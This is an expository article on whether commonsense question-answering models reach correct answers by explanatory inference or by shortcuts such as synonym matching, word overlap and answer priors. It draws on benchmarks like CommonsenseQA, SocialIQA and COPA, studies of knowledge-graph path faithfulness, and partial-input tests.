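# Do Correct Answers from Commonsense Language Models Reflect Explanatory Reasoning or Shortcuts?

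## What separates an explanation from a shortcut

Commonsense question answering is an artificial intelligence task in which a computer program answers questions using everyday knowledge that the text leaves unstated. Researchers have used such questions since the early 2010s to measure how well programs understand ordinary situations. Today they mostly test language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The questions are usually multiple choice, so they are easy to mark, but a correct choice does not show how the model arrived at it.

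In a made-up question, Lena walks home through a downpour without an umbrella, and a model is asked why she changed her clothes when she got in. The options are (a) the rain had soaked them, (b) she was going to a party, and (c) they no longer fit her. The model could choose (a) by reasoning about causes. Heavy rain would soak Lena's clothes because she had nothing to keep it off, and wet clothes are cold and unpleasant to sit in. It could also choose (a) by matching words, since "rain" means nearly the same as "downpour" and often appears near "umbrella", and neither of the other options mentions the weather.

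Word matching and causal reasoning both give the correct answer to the original question, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a model used. Suppose instead that Lena watches the downpour from her living room and then changes her clothes because friends have invited her out. A model that matches words would still choose the rain as the cause, while one that reasons causally would choose the invitation, since the rain never touched her.

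An *explanatory inference* supplies a cause, motive, purpose or property that makes the answer correct. A *shortcut* reaches the right answer without the inference the question's author meant to test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a machine learning survey, defines shortcuts more formally. A task maps input features to a target, but only some of those features are relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between the target and an irrelevant feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones.

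The survey's running example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the program can do well by looking at the background, but this fails for a landbird beside a lake. Whether using a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature. Models learn shortcuts because training rewards the right label however they reach it, and the irrelevant feature is often easier to learn.

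### The main shortcuts

*Synonymy* means having the same or nearly the same meaning. A model asked what will happen to someone who has noticed children singing at a playground may infer that this person is "happy" and then pick the option "joy". *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi, 2019) described this step as "merely leveraging synonymy".

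*Lexical overlap* is a cruder shortcut, in which a model favours an option because it repeats words from the question or its context. If the question is "Why did Omar put the soup back on the stove?", the option "The soup was cold" repeats "soup", while "He was late for work" does not. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists several related shortcuts in question answering, including matching on rare words that the question and answer share and favouring answers of a particular length.

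*Word association* links words that differ in meaning but often appear together. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the sentence "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" and ask what was going so fast. It is common sense that racecars are fast, but a program that relies on this can answer without working out which vehicle passed which, which is what the question is about. Levesque and his colleagues therefore recommend replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

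An *answer prior* is how likely a model finds an answer before it takes the situation into account. For example, "happy" is a common answer to questions about how somebody feels, whatever has happened to them. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) illustrate the risk of relying on this prior with a question about Tracy, who took Jesse's students on a field trip and paid for everyone. A model can rank the options for describing Tracy ("giving", "selfish" and "very generous") without reading about the trip.

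Finally, right and wrong options may differ in *style*. People who invent wrong answers fall into habits, such as writing negations, and a model that has learned to avoid options with "not" will score above chance. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

Not all of these shortcuts have the same origin, which affects what a test designer can do about them. Differences in style come from how the dataset was built, and a better procedure can reduce them. The association between racecars and speed exists in the world and in nearly any large body of text, so a designer can only avoid it question by question. Even that is difficult. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a rule against questions solvable by simple co-occurrence has to specify which texts to check, and that large collections of text keep changing.

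### When matching meanings is part of the job

Unlike the other shortcuts, recognising synonyms is necessary for understanding language. A reader who works out that Lena got wet in the downpour still has to recognise that "the rain" in option (a) refers to the downpour.

Some questions require matching meanings. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) labelled the skills a person would use to answer 100 questions from their benchmark, *CommonsenseQA*. Of these questions, 6% required knowing that one concept is a definition of another, 41% required spatial knowledge and 23% required knowledge of cause and effect, with many requiring more than one skill. On the definitional questions, a model that matches meanings has done at least part of what the question writer wanted.

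More often, the synonym match comes at the end of an inference. One CommonsenseQA question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "coffee cup", "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". The natural answer, a bathtub, is not listed. A person has to infer that submerging takes a vessel large enough for a body, then recognize that "whirlpool bath" names one. Matching synonyms is a shortcut only when it replaces that inference. A path of the form "downpour, therefore rain, therefore (a)" is a shortcut because it leaves out wet clothes.

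### The question sets

Talmor and colleagues designed CommonsenseQA to block word matching. They began with ConceptNet, a *knowledge graph* that stores facts as concepts joined by named relations, such as "gambler, CapableOf, lose money". They discarded very general relations such as RelatedTo, then picked one source concept and three target concepts that stand in the same relation to it. "River", for instance, has the relation AtLocation to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

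Paid workers then wrote three questions mentioning the source concept, each with one of the targets as its answer and the other two as wrong options. Since all three targets have the same link to "river", a model cannot use that link to pick the right one. Workers were also told to avoid words strongly related to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door". They added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own, for a total of five options. Other workers checked the results, and 12,247 questions remained.

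A graph path between the right two concepts may have little to do with why an answer is right, because the question writers never saw the relation and often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from an AtLocation link, but its answer depends on a social convention.

Four other benchmarks recur in this research:

- SocialIQA, which Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *Social IQA*, introduced, describes a short social situation and asks about motives, reactions or what happens before or after, with three options. To keep style from giving the answer away, some of the wrong options are correct answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex did before spilling the food rather than what Alex will do next.
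- COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, gives a one-sentence premise and asks which of two alternatives is more plausibly its cause or its result. In one of the sample questions that Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, provides, a man has broken his toe, and the candidate causes are a hole in his sock and a hammer dropped on his foot.
- The Winograd Schema Challenge uses twin sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the same with "small". The swap changes what "it" refers to, so a cue that ignores the swapped word will be wrong on one of the twins.
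- HellaSwag, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, presents the beginning of a video description or a how-to article and four possible endings. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the makers repeatedly replaced those that a classifier could easily spot, a procedure called adversarial filtering.

COPA comes closest to explicitly testing explanatory inference. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) motivates it by noting that people who read a sentence like "The man lost his balance on the ladder" imagine what led to it and what followed. Both alternatives in a COPA question are conceivable, and the premise entails neither, so a reader cannot choose between them by logic alone.

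### How a model picks an option

A person compares the options. A language model in its basic form does something rather different: it assigns a probability to every possible string of text, including the handful of strings on the list. It reads the question *x* and computes the probability of an option *y* one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole option:

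$$P(y|x)=\prod_{j=1}^{\ell}P(y_j|x,y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1})$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the option. Each factor is at most one, so long options tend to lose. Researchers therefore often take the average of the logarithms instead, and the option with the highest average counts as the model's answer:

$$s(y|x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\log P(y_j|x,y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1})$$

Neither formula contains a term for reasons. Anything that makes an option likely to follow the question raises its score, whether that is a causal link, a shared word or how often people write the phrase, so a right answer is poor evidence of reasoning. Wording can also lower the score of a correct option. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was asked for the most populous nation in North America and scored "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada"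 above "U.S. of A.". The rarer name scored lower because it shares probability with more common names for the same country. A wrong answer of this kind is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

"Surface Form Competition: Why the Highest Probability Answer Isn't Always Right" proposes scoring each option by how much the question *raises* its probability. The score is P(y|x), the probability of option y after question x, divided by the probability of y after a neutral phrase. For example, the COPA premise "The bar closed because" has the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In an invented case, "it was crowded" has a probability of 0.003 after the full premise and 0.002 after "because" alone, while "it was 3 AM" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. "It was crowded" has the higher raw probability, but "it was 3 AM" has the higher score, at 10 compared with 1.5.

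This correction removes much of the answer prior but not the other shortcuts. For example, the word "downpour" makes "rain" more likely, so the ratio rises just as it would if the model had inferred why Lena was wet.

Current models usually write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reports that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" could already get valid reasoning from models with over 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model predicts its answer from both the question and the reasoning it has written, so the written steps can affect the answer. But they may not, because the model can still use word matches in the question.

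### Three questions about an explanation

Talk of a model "having an explanation" runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them often says little about the others.

A *reasoning path* is a chain of intermediate statements or graph relations that links a situation to an answer. A *rationale* is a reason for an answer, written by a person or a model. A reader can judge the *plausibility* of either one, meaning how convincing it is as an explanation, without knowing anything about how the model works.

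Whether a model can recognise or produce a good explanation is a question about ability. According to Kocijan and colleagues, several researchers were already suggesting in 2013 that programs should have to explain their choices on Winograd sentences, to guard against their succeeding without common sense. But a model might give an excellent explanation of the wet clothes when asked and still have picked (a) because of the word "rain".

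A path or rationale is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. The rationale "I chose (a) because it mentions rain" could be perfectly faithful, even though it would convince nobody as a reason for changing clothes. The account of cold, wet cloth is plausible but may be unfaithful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some authors use "faithful" differently, to describe output that sticks to the user's input.

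A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to information about how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision it is supposed to describe. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict what it will do, which suggests that the explanations have some connection with the decisions.

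A correct answer can reflect both explanatory reasoning and a shortcut if faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for treating it that way because an all-or-nothing standard may be unrealistically high. The degree is difficult to measure because researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly and have to rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

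## Right answers reached by unconvincing paths

To judge whether a model reached an answer through an explanation, a researcher needs to see intermediate steps. Around 2020, researchers often got these steps by combining a language model with a knowledge graph, so that each answer came with a path of short statements or named relations. COMET-DynaGen, which Bosselut and colleagues first posted in 2019, is one such system. The remark about "merely leveraging synonymy" comes from their discussion of its paths.

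These systems are obsolete for answering questions. COMET-DynaGen runs on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, while current models are far larger and write out their reasoning as ordinary text. But COMET-DynaGen's scoring rule is short enough to follow by hand, so one can see where a synonym match enters the answer and how much it counts.

### How COMET-DynaGen scores an answer

Earlier systems looked up words from the question in a fixed knowledge graph. The lookup discards the context, so a system given "they went to the club" may retrieve facts about the weapon. Existing graphs are also unlikely to have an entry for a situation like Kai noticing that things are getting out of control and keeping his temper.

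Bosselut and colleagues instead generate the facts they need with COMET, a language model trained further on ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events. ATOMIC links each event to short statements through nine relations, such as what the person wants next, how they react, and what they needed to do beforehand. COMET takes a new situation and one of these relations and generates a new statement, such as "Kai wants to avoid trouble".

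These statements form a small graph. The situation links to each generated inference, and each inference links to every answer option, so a path runs from the situation through an inference to an option. The method allows longer chains, but the experiments use only one layer of inferences.

COMET gives each path two scores. The *path score* measures how likely COMET finds the inference *g*, given the situation *c* and the relation *r*:

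$$\text{path score}=s(g|c,r)$$

Here *s* is the average log-probability per token, the same measure a basic language model uses to rank options. It is never above zero, and a likely inference scores close to zero.

The *answer score* measures how much the inference supports an option *a* as an answer to the question *q*:

$$\text{answer score}=s(a|g,q)-s(a|q)$$

The first term measures how likely the option is under COMET, given the inference. The second is the answer prior, which Bosselut and colleagues estimate by replacing the situation with the single word "PersonX", the placeholder that begins every ATOMIC training example.

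The system adds the two scores for each path, then combines all the paths that lead to an option:

$$\text{option score}=\log\sum_{g}\exp(\text{path score}+\text{answer score})$$

Taking exponentials makes every path's weight positive and gives a path with a high total much more influence than the rest. The system then adds a direct score, which is the answer score computed with the situation itself in place of an inference. The system's answer is the option with the highest sum.

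The system never trains on SocialIQA questions, which keeps it from learning stylistic shortcuts from quirks in how that dataset's options are worded. It could still use synonyms as a shortcut, since COMET can learn them from any ordinary text.

### Four displayed cases

The paper shows four SocialIQA questions, with two generated paths for each. In the table below, the first inference for each question contributed most to the system's final choice.

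| Situation and question | Generated inference | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse easily drives Ash to the airport. How would Jesse feel afterwards? | Jesse wants to go home | drained (correct) |
| | Jesse wanted to be helpful | went to the ticket counter |
| Quinn jumps off the roof of his house and has trouble breathing. How would you describe Quinn? | Quinn gets hurt | foolish (correct) |
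| | Quinn wants to get medical help | light-headed |
| Alex notices children singing at the playground. What will happen to Alex? | Alex is happy | joy (correct) |
| | Alex wants to go home | tell the children to stop |
| Taylor is close to winning the game and runs for home plate. What will Taylor want to do next? | Taylor wants to celebrate | celebrate the win |
| | Taylor wants to be home | wanted to score (correct) |

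Bosselut and colleagues present the Jesse and Quinn examples as successes. Quinn's path is the better of the two, because injury is a predictable result of jumping off a roof and a large part of why jumping was foolish. Three other systems, including COMET scoring the options directly, got the Quinn question wrong.

Jesse's path is less convincing because it runs from effect to cause. People usually want to go home because they are drained. The path may also be unnecessary, since the question asks for a feeling and "drained" is the only feeling among the options (the third is "dropped me off at the airport").

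In Taylor's case, the system inferred that Taylor wants to celebrate and then chose "celebrate the win", which is wrong. The word "celebrate" appears in both the inference and the option, so lexical overlap may have contributed to the choice. The other path leads from "Taylor wants to be home" to the correct answer, "wanted to score". The paper says people would not consider this path explanatory, but it doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that "be home" sounds like being in one's own house. If "home" meant home plate, the path would explain Taylor's purpose reasonably well, since a baseball player scores by reaching home plate. The scores are not enough to tell which sense COMET had picked up, if either.

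Alex's case is the only one in which the whole system reached the right answer by a path its designers found uninteresting. In Taylor's case, the second path pointed to the right answer but did not determine the system's answer.

An example from the paper's other dataset has the opposite problem. Daniel is excited to get a remote control boat for his birthday and asks his dad to drive him to the lake. One of the correct labels for his feelings is "excited", and the displayed path reaches it through "Daniel wants to try something new". That is a sensible reason for excitement, but the story already uses the word "excited", so a model could copy the answer without needing a reason.

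These examples show that such paths occur. Two of the four displayed cases have weak paths, but that doesn't show how common weak paths are overall, because the authors picked the cases to illustrate strengths and weaknesses.

### Was Alex's happiness an inference?

The path from the singing children to "joy" has two steps. The first goes from Alex noticing the singing to Alex being happy, and the second matches "happy" to its synonym "joy". The first step is harder to dismiss. The situation does not mention Alex's mood, and the wrong options, "hurt the children" and "tell the children to stop", would suit somebody annoyed by the noise. The correct answer therefore depends on whether Alex likes the singing, which the first step determines. If COMET inferred happiness from the singing, the synonym match only connected that conclusion to the wording of an option, much as a reader connects "the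 rain" to Lena's downpour.

However, COMET may have written "happy" because happiness is a common reaction in all sorts of situations. Bosselut and colleagues subtract the answer prior for this reason, but only from the answer score. The path score has no such correction, so an inference can score well because it is common. In that case, the prior still affects the first step, and the synonym match carries that effect to the answer option. One could check by changing the situation so that the children are fighting and seeing whether COMET still writes that Alex is happy, but the displayed case has only one version.

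Even if the singing did make Alex happy, the path is a weak explanation because it leaves out why. For instance, Alex might like music or enjoy seeing children have fun.

The scoring rule gives such a path a lot of weight. Suppose COMET generates only the two inferences in the table and scores them for the option "joy" as follows (all numbers are invented).

| Inference | Path score | Answer score | Total | Exponential of total |
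|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex is happy | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.67 |
| Alex wants to go home | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.50 |

The exponentials sum to 4.17, and the synonym path contributes 3.67, about 88%. COMET scores going home as the likelier inference, but this makes little difference because "happy" raises the score for "joy" much more.

Subtracting the prior does not penalise the synonym, because "joy" was unlikely until "happy" appeared. If "joy" is a single token, an answer score of 2.0 means the inference makes it about 7.4 times as likely, for example raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.148. If COMET had instead written "Alex loves music", and this raised the probability of "joy" from 0.02 to 0.06, the answer score would be the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The inference that gives a reason would then score lower than the one that restates the answer.

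### How much the generated paths add

COMET-DynaGen answered 52.6% of SocialIQA's test questions correctly, compared with 49.0% for COMET using only the direct score, about 42% for the best plain GPT-2 model, and 33.3% expected from guessing. RoBERTa-large, which unlike these models was trained on SocialIQA, reached 77.0%, and people reached 84.4%.

The generated inferences therefore added 3.6 percentage points, a net gain of about 80 questions out of 2,217. On the separate development set, they added only 1.4 points, or about 27 questions out of 1,952. Direct scoring could probably also answer most of the questions that the full system answered correctly.

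The displayed paths are partly faithful, because the system does compute its answer from their scores. But the direct score is added to the same sum, and the table of cases omits it. The path that contributed most may not have changed which option won. Testing this would require deleting the inference and scoring the options again. The scores also come from a neural network, so even a decisive path does not explain why COMET associates "joy" with "happy".

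Bosselut and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 5% on situations longer than one sentence. They also found that weak paths like Taylor's were more common in these situations. COMET was worse there at generating inferences relevant to the question.

Adding more paths did not help either. The standard method produced graphs with an average of 10.6 nodes and reached 50.1% on the development set. A broader search produced 83 nodes and reached 50.0%, and the other methods did slightly worse. The authors found it encouraging that extra, less precise inferences did little harm, but acknowledged that the system has difficulty using richer knowledge. If a larger graph contains better explanations as well as more noise, adding up scores this way does not pick out the better explanations.

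### How people rate graph paths

Researchers have to sample paths and ask people about them to learn how often they are unconvincing. Paul and Frank (2019) did this in *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs* for a related task, in which a model names the human need behind a character's behaviour in a short story. Their system searches ConceptNet for the shortest paths between words in the story and needs such as "rest" or "status", then ranks the paths by how central their concepts are in that part of the graph. For a character who drives home after an exhausting day, it finds a path from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest".

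Three experts rated paths for 50 randomly chosen sentences. All the paths included the correct need, so the experts judged only the route to it. By majority vote, 34% of the paths gave relevant information about the missing link, and another 24% did so partly. The other 42% were irrelevant, although in some of these the first and last concepts had a relevant connection that the path did not express. The experts agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But with only 50 cases, the 34% could easily be off by ten points.

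Paths of this quality still helped the model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, rose from 37.7 without any paths to 39.4 with the top-ranked ones. With randomly chosen paths it was 36.6, so the choice of path mattered. Some of the selected paths were still odd. The model correctly labelled a story about an after-school art club, but one of the paths it received ran from "curiosity" through "cat" to "art".

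*CO-NNECT* (Becker, Korfhage and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of making paths, using argumentative texts instead of questions. The methods were a classifier that names a direct relation between two concepts, a version of COMET trained on ConceptNet, and Paul and Frank's search through the fixed graph. Annotators judged whether each path explained the connection between two sentences. On one of the two datasets, they rated 89% of the classifier's links as relevant or very relevant, compared with 77% of COMET's paths and 58% of those from the fixed graph. The figures for the other dataset were almost the same.

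Much of the difference comes from vague links. RelatedTo, which records only that two concepts are somehow related, made up about 71% of the relations in the fixed-graph paths. In one example, the first sentence is about deleting a Facebook account and the second is about personal data boosting the company's value. The classifier linked "facebook" to "data" with the relation HasA. The graph search linked "facebook" to "book" and "book" to "data", both through RelatedTo. The first of those links looks like a spelling match, and the path is irrelevant to the argument.

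Longer paths also allowed more irrelevant steps. Annotators compared a direct link with a longer path between the same concepts for ten pairs of sentences in each dataset, and preferred the direct link in 90% of cases. On one dataset, every longer path contained an irrelevant or uninformative concept, and half contained a misleading one. Yet 30% of them also contained a concept that was important to the explanation but missing from the direct link. Twenty pairs are too few for firm percentages, but they show why a shorter path is not always a better explanation. For example, a direct link from "downpour" to "changed clothes" would leave out the wet cloth.

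In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019) collected judgements on a larger scale, covering about 90,000 pairs of paths. They asked crowd workers which of two paths was more natural, deliberately leaving "natural" undefined. To check agreement, they had 16 people judge each of 59 pairs. About 70% of the individual answers matched the majority choice for their pair, so people share some sense of what makes a good path, but many comparisons are close.

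One standard ranking method chose a bad path from "lead" to "poison", in which "lead" is a synonym of "take", "take" is distinct from "give", and "give" is related to "poison". The synonym link uses "lead" as a verb, so from the first step the path no longer refers to the metal. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the crowd's judgements ranked a path through "toxic" and "lethal" higher.

Synonym links are not always this bad. The same model gave a high rating to a path in which lead has the property "toxic", "toxic" is related to "toxicant", and "toxicant" is a synonym of "poison". Toxicity explains the connection and the synonym only completes it, as "joy" does in the example about Alex's happiness. However, the workers judged paths without seeing a question, so their ratings reflect whether a path makes sense in general, not whether it is relevant to a particular answer.

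Some designers remove synonym links. In *Connecting the Dots*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 to write paths between a concept in the question and a concept in an option. Before training, they discarded seven relations they considered uninformative and of little help in answering questions, including Synonym, RelatedTo, Antonym and several that record word origins. A link such as UsedFor or Causes describes how things in the world are related, while Synonym describes a relation between words, and RelatedTo doesn't specify any relation.

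People rated the resulting paths highly, with an average of 87.5% for relevance on CommonsenseQA questions. This figure is not directly comparable to Paul and Frank's 34%, because Wang and colleagues averaged ratings from 1 to 5 and converted them to percentages, while Paul and Frank reported the share of paths that fully met a standard.

The filter can remove relevant relations. One CommonsenseQA question asks what type of cards James chose when he decided not to print them because he wanted to be more personal. The relevant path is that "handwritten" is an antonym of "print", and a generator without Antonym would have to express this another way. Near-synonyms can also remain under other relations. One path from the filtered generator connects "magazine" to "bookstore" by stating that a magazine is a book. Removing Synonym from the graph also does not stop the language model that reads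 the question from matching synonyms in the text.

### Do the displayed paths drive the answers?

The ratings so far measure the paths' plausibility, not their faithfulness. A direct test of whether the paths affect the answers is to damage the graph and see whether the answers change. Later experiments that edit a model's chain of thought use a similar approach.

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) did this with two systems, RN and MHGRN. In both, a language model processes the question and an answer option, while a second module processes the part of ConceptNet that connects them. The module assigns each path a weight, called attention, and researchers had been presenting the paths with the most attention as explanations.

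The authors trained each system with the original graph, froze it, and then altered every link in the graph. The four simpler methods were to swap relations between links, replace a relation with the least plausible alternative, attach a link to an unrelated concept, and delete all but ten links. A fifth method used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to find relations that made the facts implausible to people while keeping the system's answers correct. For example, it changed the link between "print" and "handwritten" from Antonym to NotDesires.

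| Graph given to the system | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Relations chosen by reinforcement learning | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

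The results differ between the two datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, damaging the graph made almost no difference to accuracy, even when the graph was nearly empty. Whatever the systems gained from having a graph module therefore did not depend on the graph's facts at test time. A path displayed for one of these answers would explain very little about how the system reached it.

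On CommonsenseQA, simple damage to the graph wiped out its benefit, which suggests that the systems were using something in it. The reinforcement learning method kept a little over half of the benefit with relations that make little sense to people. So some nonsensical graphs work, but random ones did not, and it took a search that rewarded correct answers to find those that did. The graph added less than four points on CommonsenseQA, and the systems got most of their correct answers without it.

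Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, 30 for each condition. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph averaged 0.36 for making sense. For relevance to the question and answer, they averaged 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. These ratings are poor for correct answers, but the raters agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.19). They also saw the top path for every option, and paths to wrong options are less likely to be relevant. The 0.08 therefore doesn't mean that only 8% of correct answers had a relevant path.

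If graph modules work without sensible facts, they may be responding to something simpler, such as the pattern of links. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) examined this in QA-GNN, another system that combines a language model with a graph module. On CommonsenseQA, the graph module alone got no more than 60% of questions right, while the language model alone got at least 70%. They then reduced the numerical description of each concept in the graph to a single number, which removes nearly everything that distinguishes "rain" from "soup". The graph module still learned to answer questions, but removing a large share of the links hurt its performance considerably.

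They then built a replacement that is not given the names of concepts. It receives each path as a sequence of relations, with every concept marked only as belonging to the question, the option or neither, and counts how often each type of path occurs. It has fewer than 5,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph module, and performed about as well or better. The names still have some influence, since they determine which links the system finds. But a reader shown the path "exhausting, fatigue, rest" is convinced by what the words mean, whereas a module like this one uses only the types of link between them.

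The path a system displays can also be misleading when its graph module and language model disagree. In *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024) point out that what the graph module computes can differ from the whole model's prediction. If the language model determines the answer, a path from the graph module doesn't explain how the system reached it. They propose a measure of this mismatch, called LM-KG Fidelity, and a training method that brings the two parts closer together. The training method improved both fidelity and accuracy on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

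### Paths that are right by coincidence

A path may also lead to the right answer by luck. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, propose a way to measure this. They study systems that fill in missing facts in general knowledge graphs, rather than commonsense questions. To test a path, they keep its starting point and its relations, follow those relations to every place they lead in the graph, and count how often the conclusion is true:

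$$\text{spuriousness}\approx 1-\frac{\text{number of routes with a true conclusion}}{\text{number of routes}}$$

In their example, a system has to work out where Tom was educated, and a correct answer is MIT. Three paths lead there:

- Tom's teacher Mary works at MIT. His other teacher, Dave, works at a high school that Tom also attended. Both routes give a true conclusion, so the spuriousness is 1 − 2/2 = 0.
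- Tom's friend John studied at MIT. Another friend, Alice, studied at Stanford, which Tom did not attend. The spuriousness is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.
- Tom was born in the same country as Jerry, who once visited MIT. The same relations also lead to two universities that Tom did not attend, so the spuriousness is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Training that rewards a system only for correct answers encourages the path through Jerry as much as the path through Mary. Adding a penalty for spurious paths made the system avoid them much more often, with accuracy comparable to that of the best existing methods.

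The measure would not catch a synonym path, because synonyms are reliable. Suppose the graph also recorded that Tom "studied at" MIT. A path from "studied at" to "educated at" would be right nearly every time, so its spuriousness would be close to zero, yet it only restates the answer. The step from "happy" to "joy" is similar.

The same concern now applies to large language models that search a knowledge graph for answers. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model can answer correctly from memory of its training data, regardless of what it found in the graph. The paper's Knowledge-Grounded Rate distinguishes answers that come fully from the graph, partly from the graph, or entirely from the model's memory, and a second measure combines this with accuracy. Both measures concern where the facts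 came from, so an answer reached through a synonym link in the graph could still count as fully grounded.

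## Tests that withhold the question

In a *partial-input test*, researchers delete the question to see whether a model needs it, just as they damage a knowledge graph to see whether a system needs the graph. If the model still tends to pick the right option, something in the options must point to the answer. Researchers usually report *choices-only accuracy*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the options alone.

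Without the story about the downpour, Lena's question is just three ordinary reasons for changing clothes. A model should get about a third of such questions right by guessing. If it does much better, the options contain clues to the right answer.

### How the test works

1. *Choose what to remove.* In COPA this is the premise, in HellaSwag the opening of the passage, and in most other sets the whole question. Some researchers put meaningless filler in its place, so that the options still follow some text.
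2. *Set a baseline.* Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Always choosing (A) does better if (A) is the right letter more often than the others, so many researchers use a *majority baseline*, the score for always choosing the commonest letter. Other simple rules may do better still. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on questions about videos, tries choosing the longest option, the shortest, the one least or most like the others, or the one that shares the most words with the question. If a rule ties several options and the right one is among them, it earns a fraction of a point, such as half a point for a two-way tie.
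3. *Run the model on the full and the partial input.* Researchers can train a model on the options alone, which lets it learn the quirks of that particular dataset. Or they can prompt an existing model, which shows how far its general knowledge takes it.
4. *Compare the answers question by question.* Suppose a model gets 80% right with the question and 50% without it. The share it gets right both times could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, and the two totals don't settle which.

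### Word cues in COPA

Early partial-input experiments on commonsense questions trained small, now outdated models, but still show most clearly how common words can give answers away. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) tested BERT and RoBERTa, with about 350 million parameters each, on COPA. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its handler.

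They began by looking for words that occur more often in right alternatives than in wrong ones, or the reverse. The *applicability* of a word *k* is the number of questions in which it occurs in one alternative but not the other:

$$\alpha_k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[k\text{ occurs in exactly one alternative of question }i]$$

Its *productivity* is the share of those questions in which the alternative with the word is correct, and its *coverage* is the share of all *n* questions to which it applies:

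$$\pi_k=\frac{\text{applicable questions where the alternative with }k\text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}\qquad \xi_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

The word "a" has the widest coverage, at 21.2%, because it occurs in just one alternative in 106 of the 500 training questions. Its productivity is 57.5%, so the alternative with "a" was right 61 times and wrong 45 times. A productivity below 50% is just as useful. The productivity of "the" is 38.8%, so a model can gain by choosing the alternative without it.

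One such word helps a model only slightly. Choosing the alternative with "a" and guessing on the other 394 questions would give about 258 right answers, or 51.6%, compared with 50% from guessing on every question. But a model can combine many weak cues. RoBERTa averaged 59.6% when trained on the alternatives without the premises.

Kavumba and colleagues then used this model to divide COPA's 500 test questions. They labeled the 190 it got right in all three training runs "easy" and the other 310 "hard". They also trained BERT and RoBERTa in the normal way, with premises. BERT got 83.9% of the easy questions right but only 71.9% of the hard ones, which suggests it was using cues in the alternatives even when it had the premise.

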